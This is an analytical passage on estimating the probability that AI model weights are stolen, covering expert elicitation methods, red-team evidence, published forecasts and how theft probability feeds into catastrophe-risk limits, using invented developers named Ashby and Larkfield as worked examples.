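So far, λ and q have been separate estimates to multiply. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to this practice in a 2008 paper on terrorism. American agencies were setting priorities with the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", where threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. Applied to weight theft, his objection is as follows.

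1. Intelligent attackers learn what they can about the defences before they decide whether and where to attack.
2. The number of attacks on a target therefore depends on how vulnerable it is, and on how vulnerable the alternatives are.
3. Multiplying separate estimates of threat and vulnerability treats them as unrelated.
4. The product can therefore misstate the risk, and can mislead a defender about which improvements will reduce it.

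Thieves can respond to better security by attacking a weaker target, so the rate of attacks on a place can depend on how well it is protected. Earthquakes don't depend on how strong the buildings are, so an engineer can safely multiply the chance of a tremor by the chance of a collapse. Suppose Ashby keeps its weights in a data centre and on a research cluster, and each year two OC4 teams attack, one at each place, each with a 3% chance of success. The expected number of thefts is 0.06 a year. If Ashby improves the data centre until the chance there is only 1%, the formula with λ unchanged gives 0.04, a reduction of a third. But if both teams notice the improvement and attack the cluster, the expected number is still 0.06.

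Averages can mislead in a similar way even for a single target. Suppose Ashby doesn't know whether a defence is sound. An attack has a 1% chance of success if the defence is sound and a 39% chance if it isn't. Ashby considers the two equally likely, so its average for q is 20%. A capable agency scouts the defence first and attacks once a year only if it is unsound, so the average for λ is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.10 expected thefts a year. The right answer is half of 0.39, or about 0.20, because the agency attacks only when the defence is unsound.

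If better defences persuade some attackers to give up altogether, λ falls along with q, and the formula instead understates the benefit. How much this matters depends on how much attackers can find out. They can learn a good deal from job advertisements, suppliers and former staff, but they are unlikely to know their chance of success at each location to within a few percentage points. The safety case could help them, so a developer may want to publish success probabilities by attacker category and give the figures for each location only to the regulator.

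Cox favoured models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst options. This kind of model calculates λ for each location instead of taking it as given. A defender using it in Ashby's case would not improve only the data centre. If the same money could reduce the chance of success to 2% in both places, there would be 0.04 expected thefts wherever the two teams went. That conclusion is sound, but calculating a probability this way requires estimates of what the weights are worth to each attacker, what an attempt costs and what the attacker can see. For states, these may be harder to estimate than λ.

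A simpler response is to give a range whose ends correspond to things attackers might do. After improving only the data centre, Ashby would report a range of 0.02 to 0.06 expected OC4 thefts. The low end assumes that both teams still attack the data centre, and the high end that both attack the cluster instead. Ashby can treat the number of attacks in the same way. If OC5 operations could be as rare as one in twenty years or as frequent as one a year, its theft probability lies between about 10% and 38%. A range that wide is awkward to use, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 18% alone. Widening an estimate by a customary margin wouldn't answer Cox, because the margin wouldn't be based on how attackers respond.

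A conditional claim is the most direct answer to the objection, provided it assumes an attack on the weakest copy. Ashby would then state that an OC4 operation has a 3% chance of success against the research cluster, and it couldn't lower that figure by improving the data centre. Attackers can still put more effort into each attempt, but the OC4 category's limits on people, time and money allow for that. A conditional claim can't provide a yearly probability of theft.

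A developer can publish the conditional figures alongside its yearly estimate and let readers substitute their own λ. Larkfield gives an OC4 operation a 25% chance of success and puts its theft probability for the year at 3%. For both to be true, Σλq can't exceed about 0.03, so even if no one else attacked, Larkfield must expect no more than one OC4 operation every eight years. A reader who expects one a year would put the theft probability at 22% or higher.

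## Getting estimates from experts and evidence

A reader who wants to replace Larkfield's λ with a better one needs a source for it, as Larkfield did. Ashby can look up its data limit and the size of its weights, but not how many intelligence agencies will attack it next year or how often they would succeed. It can't work these out from past cases either, because no theft has been publicly confirmed. A developer has to ask specialists for inputs like these.

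Asking people casually for probabilities produces poor estimates. If Ashby's head of security asks in a meeting how likely a theft is, one person may picture a criminal gang this year and another a foreign agency over five years, and the rest may follow whoever speaks first. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists, and many of its rules exist to prevent these problems.

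### From a question to a combined estimate

Suppose Ashby wants the success probability for OC4 operations. A sound procedure has seven steps.

1. Fix the question and the period. "Could a state steal our weights?" becomes "What is the chance that one OC4 operation begun in 2027 will obtain a working copy of Ashby's main model?"
2. Split the question into parts. Ashby asks separately about getting into the network, reaching the weights and copying them out, each time assuming that the previous step worked.
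3. Brief the experts. Everyone gets the same description of the defences, the same test results and the same history of comparable breaches.
4. Take private estimates. Each expert writes down a best guess, a range and the reasons for them before hearing anyone else's.
5. Discuss the results. A facilitator shows the estimates without names and asks for the arguments behind the highest and lowest.
6. Take private estimates again.
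7. Combine the second set, using a rule that Ashby chose before it saw any answers.

Small ambiguities in a question can greatly distort the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated several expert studies with AI models in place of the experts. One question concerned the ransom paid after a cyberattack. The briefing gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and an amount of $550,000 for those who do. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, although the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers made that explicit, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Questions about theft can be ambiguous in the same way, because an expert asked for "the chance that a state steals the weights" may or may not assume that a state tries.

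The briefing should include past frequencies. A forecaster in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes starting with "a historical base rate" and then adjusting it for current circumstances. The record of weight theft is consistent with an annual rate anywhere from almost zero to 20%, so Ashby should add related frequencies, such as how often intruders have stolen source code from technology companies.

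Most elicitation procedures derive from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their estimates and reasons, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has only two rounds, and the experts talk in between. Each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range.

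The fourth number, the expert's confidence in the range, lets an analyst compare ranges given at different confidence levels. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 4% and a range of 2% to 8%, with 60% confidence in that range. To convert it to a 90% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 1% to 10%.

Getting estimates from experts is slow and can be expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts over multiple years. AI developers don't have that long, because a new model can change what attackers can do within months.

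### Cooke's method: weights that experts earn

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to give every expert equal weight. In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Cooke's calibration score measures how far an expert's results depart from that pattern. It starts from the quantity

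2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four intervals. A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom converts this into the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. Here are three imaginary experts.

| Expert | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest | Calibration score |
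| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Half the true answers fell outside Expert C's ranges, when only a tenth should have, so Expert C has almost no influence on the result. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by answering "between 0% and 100%" to nearly everything. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Climate scientists used the method with 22 experts in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

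Suitable calibration questions about theft are scarce. With only four questions, an expert as overconfident as C would score 0.25 and the best possible score would be 0.84, so the better expert would get about three times the weight. With 20 questions, the better expert would get thousands of times the weight. Ashby can find more questions in its own records, such as how many staff clicked on the link in the last phishing test, how many days each of the last ten urgent repairs took, and how long the monitoring team needed to notice a staged copy.

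Good answers to these questions would show that an expert understands ordinary security at Ashby, but not that they can judge an OC5 operation, so I would be wary of using the scores to decide that estimate.

### What happened when RAND asked 32 experts

RAND's 2024 work on model weights is the best available test of expert elicitation on this subject. RAND interviewed 32 people: six from national security agencies, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It asked for scores on its five-point scale, asked experts to correct the tentative results, and then held workshops where they could debate in person.

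RAND gave its experts careful written definitions of a successful attack and of the victim, but it combined their answers more loosely. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the result a "conceptual average" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical one. It published one score per cell without the spread, so a reader can't distinguish a 4 that everybody accepted from a compromise between 2 and 5.

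The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking. Their views varied much more on physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of staff, and especially on side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. Across all the vectors, they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

Expert disagreement matters most for the strongest attackers, because they can contribute most of the risk. In Ashby's table, OC4 and OC5 account for nine tenths of the expected thefts. If experts put the OC3 success probability between 0.05% and 0.2%, 20 attempts a year give between 0.01 and 0.04 expected thefts. If they put the OC5 probability between 10% and 80%, only 0.3 attempts a year give between 0.03 and 0.24, a range seven times as wide.

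Interviewing more experts wouldn't necessarily help, because they lack shared evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An outsider who reasons from published cases will therefore tend to underestimate how often such attacks happen and how often they succeed. RAND partly corrected for this by disregarding claims that an attack was infeasible when known cases contradicted them, but it could do that only where someone had published a case.

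### A six-step method, built for misuse

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to turn expert judgement into AI risk figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers deal with the harm that attackers do with an AI model's help and don't estimate the risk of weight theft, so a developer would have to adapt the method.

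1. Choose representative scenarios. The researchers' lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allowed 560 combinations, which they pruned using historical cases and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
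4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

The third step relies on experts to review figures prepared by someone else, and a reviewer might approve them without checking. To test this, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities with their supporting reasons, after falsifying three of the twelve. The reviewer objected to all three. The test is a good idea that any developer could easily copy, though one reviewer is a very small sample.

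Finding experts for the fifth step was hard. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which an OC3 group attacks smaller companies with ransomware. Each expert still had to give up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. To save effort, the researchers skipped any stage that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

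The estimates for the other scenarios came from simulated experts. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one estimate under each of five professional profiles. There was only one round, because a second hadn't noticeably improved the results. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together in the model, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities.

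If the pattern carries over to theft, Ashby could use simulated experts to check q, which is a probability, but shouldn't let them set λ, which is a quantity. λ is also the number that human experts will find hardest to estimate.

### How much depends on the choice of panel

Estimates from human experts also vary between panels. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot for the same programme, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same five questions, a difference that a developer consulting only one panel would not see. When they put those questions to five simulated experts based on GPT-5.1, the answers came within 5 percentage points of the more pessimistic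 panel.

Simulated experts add little independent opinion if they all run on the same model. In a rerun of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on one model initially differed by 2.4 points per question, but by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's arguments. The same profile on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Agreement within a single-model panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. The researchers recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Human experts in the study also moved towards their group's average, so Ashby should keep and publish both rounds of estimates.

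### Carrying the uncertainty through

Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's best guess, range and confidence, rather than using the best guess alone. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. The resulting spread of possible totals reflects the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

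Using one expert at a time keeps each expert's estimate of how often attempts happen paired with the same expert's estimate of how likely they are to succeed. Suppose one of Ashby's experts expects four OC4 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects one attempt every two years with a 20% chance. They may mean different things by "attempt". Their expected thefts are 0.04 and 0.10 a year, which average 0.07. If Ashby averages the inputs first, it gets 2.25 attempts a year with a 10.5% chance each, or 0.24 thefts a year, which is more than either expert expects.

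To adapt the method to theft, Ashby would make its own systems the target. It would still multiply the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker to get λ, and combine the probabilities of the stages to get q, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every stage. Benchmarks of AI hacking ability would still help predict how q will change when attackers get better models, but Ashby should give priority to its own security tests. The damage estimate belongs in a later part of the safety case.

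Murray and colleagues' method has two weaknesses that would carry over to weight-theft estimates. It doesn't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which is Cox's main objection, and its ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate rare extremes. Murray and colleagues also had incident data for ransomware, and no comparable data exists for weight theft. Even with that data, they advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

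### Three experts say 1%, 5% and 30%

Suppose three experts put the chance that an insider steals Ashby's weights within a year at 1%, 5% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 12%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. The cube root of their product is 0.061, which converts back to a probability of 0.061/1.061, or about 6%.

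The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. Perhaps the third expert believes a contractor can reach the weights unsupervised and the others believe nobody can. Their estimates then rest on different assumptions about Ashby. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability give 12%, and a lower figure would give too little weight to the possibility that such a contractor exists.

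The geometric mean is defensible when the experts accept the same facts and differ only in how they turn those facts into a number, and when each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. It also gives Ashby the same answer whether it combines the estimates before or after new evidence leads all three experts to revise their odds by the same factor, which the arithmetic mean does not.

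But a single expert who says "practically impossible" can sharply lower the geometric mean. If the first expert changes 1% to 0.01%, it falls from about 6% to 1.3%, while the arithmetic mean barely moves. In a safety case, I'd use the arithmetic mean as the headline figure and list the individual estimates beside it, because a dismissive expert may have overlooked a way to steal the weights. Ashby should first find out whether the contractor exists, since averaging estimates can't settle that.

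The method of combining estimates also affects Larkfield's figure. If its five specialists estimated 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 12%, the median would be 3% and the geometric mean of the odds would also give about 3%, but the arithmetic mean would be 4.5%. Larkfield could pick whichever result it preferred unless it had committed to a method in advance.

### Published forecasts of weight theft

A few people have forecast weight theft directly. The most detailed forecast is Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI. In the scenario, China steals the leading American developer's most advanced model in early 2027, but Dean gives no probability for this event. The forecast rests on Dean's own judgement, informed in part by anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Respondents showed "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a leading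 American model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that current security is far from enough to stop states. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other security professionals.

Dean's forecast also defines RAND's security levels numerically. A company meets a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching category of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. A safety case could use this definition, but a 5% chance of theft per attempt adds up to a high total risk if attempts are frequent.

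Forecasting sites offer probabilities, but their questions are narrow. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters estimated the probability that a leak or hack would release a large Meta model by the start of 2023. The median forecast was 1% and the mean was 3.4%, so here too the answer changed by a factor of three depending on how the forecasts were combined. No leak occurred by the deadline, which was the likely outcome at either figure. The LLaMA leak came soon afterward.

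A more recent Metaculus question concerns a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that a theft of OpenAI weights in that incident would be confirmed by the end of the year. A theft could have happened without being confirmed. A broader Metaculus question, on whether anyone will steal or leak a leading developer's weights before 2030, had attracted only six forecasters.

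None of these gives a developer its own theft probability, but a good forecast for the whole industry would help check a developer's estimate. If a large crowd of forecasters put the chance of a theft from at least one of six developers at 30% a year, and the six were equally exposed and independent, each would face a chance of about 6%. A developer that claimed 0.5% would then have to explain why it was so much safer than the others.

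### What a failed red-team attempt proves

Estimates should change as evidence comes in. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to incorporate new evaluations, incidents and the results of red-team exercises, in which a company authorises people to attack its systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities, so a new result for one stage of an attack automatically changes the estimate for the whole attack.

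One failed attempt proves very little. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance that they all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 5% convention used for years without a theft applies to that chance too.

| Failed attempts | Highest success probability not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Ashby claims a 3% success probability for OC4 operations. Supporting that figure through testing alone would require a test that no company will ever run, with about 100 failed attacks by teams as capable as an intelligence agency, each given up to $10 million and a year.

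A red team's failure can still change an estimate that starts from other evidence. Suppose Ashby thinks a defence is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A capable attacker would have a 2% chance of getting through a sound defence and a 50% chance of getting through a flawed one, so the average chance of success is 26%. A red team as capable as the attacker then tries once and fails, which was 98% likely if the defence was sound and 50% likely if it was flawed. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to 0.5/(0.98 + 0.5), or 34%, and the average chance of success falls to 18%. If the red team had got through, the chance of a flaw would have risen to 96% and the average to 48%.

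How much a test result should change the estimate depends on who did the testing. If a weaker team would never beat a sound defence and would beat a flawed one only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to just 47%. Exercises also tend to last only weeks and, like bounties, provide almost no evidence about bribery or threats. When a team does succeed and Ashby repairs the flaw, the estimate shouldn't return fully to its old value, because Ashby has learned that its earlier confidence was misplaced.

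Ashby can get more data from the same budget by running several short tests of each stage than by running one long attack that gets stuck at the first stage. It can give one team an ordinary employee's access and see whether the team reaches the weights, then give another team access to the weights and see whether anyone notices the copying. The results correspond to the conditional questions that the experts answered, though Ashby still has to consider whether the stages share a weakness.

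### Audits, logs and near misses

An audit mostly tests the assumptions behind an estimate. If an auditor draws 100 access requests at random and finds a second approval on every one, the true share without a second approval is probably below 3%. That supports one factor in the estimate of insider theft, but it isn't evidence about a foreign agency's chances. A bad finding can matter far more. If the auditor finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a research machine, the experts should redo their estimates.

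Incident logs can help Ashby estimate λ, provided it allows for the attacks it missed. Suppose it logged six OC3 campaigns in a year, and its staff noticed four of ten staged campaigns. A detection rate of 40% implies about 15 real campaigns. But four out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would mean between 8 and 49 campaigns. Real attackers may be harder to spot than testers, in which case the number would be higher still.

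Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than thefts. Suppose that in two years, three criminal groups reached the network that holds Ashby's weights before staff stopped them, and that experts give an intruder who gets that far a 10% chance of stealing them. That implies 0.15 expected thefts a year from OC3, but Ashby's table has 0.02. Either the 10% is much too high or the table is wrong, and Ashby can't leave both in its safety case. In all three incidents the earlier defences failed and the last one held, so the incidents don't prove that the defences work.

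### Why distrust the experts?

People are often too confident in the ranges they give. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might hope. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from. Simulated experts are also overconfident. When Lorenz and Fritz tested them on questions with known answers, the experts' ranges contained the right answer only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Practice questions with quick feedback can help, as can a facilitator who asks each expert how their estimate could be wrong.

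Expert opinion can also lag behind the technology. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon afterwards suggested that these forecasts were far too low. Attackers use the same models, so experts who rely on an outdated picture of AI tools will underestimate future attacks. Ashby should brief its experts on current hacking evaluations and ask them for new estimates whenever the results rise sharply.

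Classified knowledge is harder to use, because the people who know most about OC4 and OC5 can't explain their reasons to the rest of the panel. A separate panel of people with security clearance could see the same description of Ashby's defences and release only their numbers. Alternatively, a government agency could supply λ for states while the developer's panel estimates q. Outsiders couldn't check the cleared estimate in either case, and an agency might not want to reveal how many operations it can see. The safety case should therefore report the cleared estimate separately and not average it with the others.

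Employees who judge their own company have a conflict of interest, because a high estimate could delay a product or embarrass a colleague. Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked at leading AI companies, but RAND asked them about an average technology company, so their employers had little at stake. Ashby's staff would be estimating the risk at their own company. The panel should still include them, because they know which controls people quietly ignore. An outside organisation can run the elicitation, keep individual answers from Ashby's management, and recruit at least half the panel from outside Ashby. It should publish the two groups' results side by side, so that a regulator can see if, for example, employees estimate 2% and outsiders with the same access to evidence estimate 8%.

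## From theft probability to total risk and its limit

Stealing model weights doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The harm comes later, if the thief, or somebody who gets the copy from the thief, uses the model to cause a catastrophe. To compare theft with a model's other dangers, a developer has to multiply the theft probability by two more numbers:

risk from theft = P × K × H

P is the theft probability for the year. K is the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, whether within weeks or after years. H is the harm from that catastrophe. A developer that wants only the chance of a catastrophe can leave out H and calculate P × K.

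### What counts as a catastrophe?

K is undefined until the developer decides which events count as catastrophic, and Anthropic has used more than one definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. In a proposal for legislators, Anthropic (2026) instead recommended the definition in California's law SB 53, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a gang used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the attack might meet SB 53's definition without coming near the policy's, so K could be hundreds of times higher under SB 53.

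The model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rough idea of K and H for biological weapons, based on historical cases, expert elicitation and the record of comparable events. It considers AI systems that enable a further 10% of people with a science degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that help them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

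The paper isn't about theft, but a stolen model posted online without its safeguards could be such a system. If it gave attackers that much help, and openly available models took a year to catch up, K would be about 0.85%. If the chance that the model was that capable were only one in eight, K would be about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

Tests of the model that customers use may understate what a thief could do with the weights. Anthropic removed some of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to make the model less dangerous. The company considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could effectively undo the removal through further training. A developer should therefore estimate K by testing a copy that its staff have retrained as an attacker might.

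### A secret copy and a published one

A state that steals a model may keep the copy secret, because sharing it would give up its advantage. A criminal gang may sell it to anyone, and an activist may publish it. Once a copy spreads, the group that could misuse it grows from one organisation to potentially everyone with enough computing power.

For a secretive thief, K combines the chance that the thief causes a catastrophe directly with the chance that the copy leaks and somebody else causes one. The next table applies this to Ashby, whose theft probability is 18% a year. For illustration, it uses an assumed 1% chance of catastrophe once a copy has spread. The chance that the thief causes one directly is zero for OC3, 0.05% for OC4 and 0.01% for OC5.

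| Category | Expected thefts a year | Chance that the copy spreads | K | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3 | 0.02 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| OC4 | 0.06 | 15% | 0.2% | 1 in 8,300 |
| OC5 | 0.12 | 4% | 0.05% | 1 in 16,700 |
| All | 0.20 | | | 1 in 2,600 |

Crime syndicates carry out only a tenth of the expected thefts but account for more than half of the risk. Making Ashby immune to them would barely change its theft probability but would halve its risk of catastrophe. A developer that tried only to minimise P would spend its money defending against other attackers instead.

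The ranking depends on what the model can do. If the stolen model could design new weapons, a state's own use might be the main danger. If the OC5 figure for direct use rises from 0.01% to 1%, OC5 accounts for about four fifths of a much larger total. A safety case should therefore give K separately for each attacker category, with a sentence on what that attacker would probably do with the copy.

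### From a limit back to a security requirement

A regulator can work backwards through the same chain to find out how secure the weights need to be. Here is an example with invented figures.

1. The regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the developer's models cause a catastrophe.
2. It allots a fifth of this to theft, which gives 1 in 50,000.
3. It puts K at 1 in 1,000.
4. The highest acceptable theft probability is 1/50,000 divided by 1/1,000, which is 1/50, or 2% a year.

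Larkfield, at 3%, would narrowly exceed the limit, and Ashby would exceed it ninefold. But these results change in proportion to K, which has the least evidence of any input.

| Chance of catastrophe after a theft (K) | Highest acceptable theft probability per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |

With the same defences and the same attackers, Ashby is either 90 times over the limit or just within it, depending on K. Security specialists can't determine K, because it depends on biology, the thief's plans and how soon similar models become freely available. A developer should therefore show the result for several values of K, so that readers who disagree with its choice can see the effect of using another. The strictest limit in the table would also be nearly impossible to verify from experience. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500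 company-years without a theft to support a rate of 0.2% a year.

The total risk also depends on the period it covers. A 2% risk of theft each year becomes about 6% over three years, and the chance of a catastrophe from theft rises to about 1 in 17,000. If the regulator meant 1 in 50,000 to cover the model's three-year life, the developer would have to keep the theft probability below about 0.7% a year.

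Engineers need a success probability for each attacker category, since they can't control how many groups attack. If Ashby divides the 1 in 50,000 equally among its three categories and uses the earlier values of K, it gets these limits.

| Category | Present success probability | Highest acceptable | Improvement needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 30-fold |
| OC4 | 3% | 0.17% | 18-fold |
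| OC5 | 40% | 4.4% | 9-fold |

The equal split is arbitrary, and Ashby could give more of the allowance to whichever category is hardest to stop. It probably couldn't reach 4.4% for OC5, because RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and Anthropic still places targeted state attacks outside its standard. Ashby would then have three options. It could reduce K, for example by not training the model in dangerous subjects. It could persuade the regulator to allot more of the total to theft. Or it could delay creating the weights until it can protect them.

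### Who has set a risk tolerance?

Risk tolerance is the highest risk that a developer or regulator will accept. Nuclear regulators have expressed it in numbers for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and its benchmark for a large early release of radiation is ten times stricter. The difference reflects the containment building, which should hold most of the radiation even if the core melts. K plays the same role in the theft calculation, but a developer has no equivalent of the containment building once it loses control of a copy.

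Aviation regulators set a limit on total risk and divided it among possible failures. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore aimed for one such accident per ten million hours, assumed about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. An AI regulator could use the same method but would have to guess the starting figure, because leading AI models have no comparable accident record.

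The proposal to give AI companies numerical risk limits goes back to *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. One of their examples caps, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases, so they recommended using risk limits to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. The same compromise would work for theft. A regulator could use the backward calculation to choose a security level, then audit whether the company has reached it.

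Later proposals use the numbers more directly. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a preset limit before certifying a model. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds "so that we know when we are approaching them". They reviewed the frameworks of companies that had signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. For hacking, most companies that set a threshold define it by what a model can do, while Meta's thresholds refer to outcomes such as large-scale fraud. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

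The EU's Code of Practice requires each developer that signs it to define and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and the developer may add risk estimates. The developer must also leave a safety margin and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A developer could satisfy this part of the Code with a probability limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or without using probabilities.

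Choosing a limit is a political decision that calculation can't settle. A company that picks 1 in 10,000 is deciding how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it and may not use its products. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers. But if Ashby deploys a model with a 1 in 2,600 yearly chance of catastrophe from theft, it has accepted that risk even if it never wrote the figure down. A published limit gives legislators something specific to debate, unlike a phrase such as "highly protected".

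A company that sets its own limit can also loosen it. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a leading developer's threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. GovAI values the transparency of Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Both problems would remain if Anthropic described risk with numbers instead of adjectives. To solve them, an outside body would have to keep the limit fixed and check the estimate.

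### What does "significantly more likely" allow?

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include a standard for theft that refers to the resulting danger but doesn't give a number. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that certain people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Which people depends on the model's abilities.

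| What the model can do | Who must not become significantly more dangerous | Security this would probably take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Threat actors, including well-resourced ones | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
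| Automate research in key fields such as AI | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 |

The table follows the logic of K, since it sets the security requirement by what a thief could do with the model. The last row may be too lenient by that standard. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states, but a state might make it a top priority to steal a model that automates AI research, and that would be an OC5 operation. Anthropic would adjust the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, so states inside such a regime wouldn't count as threats to each other's weights.

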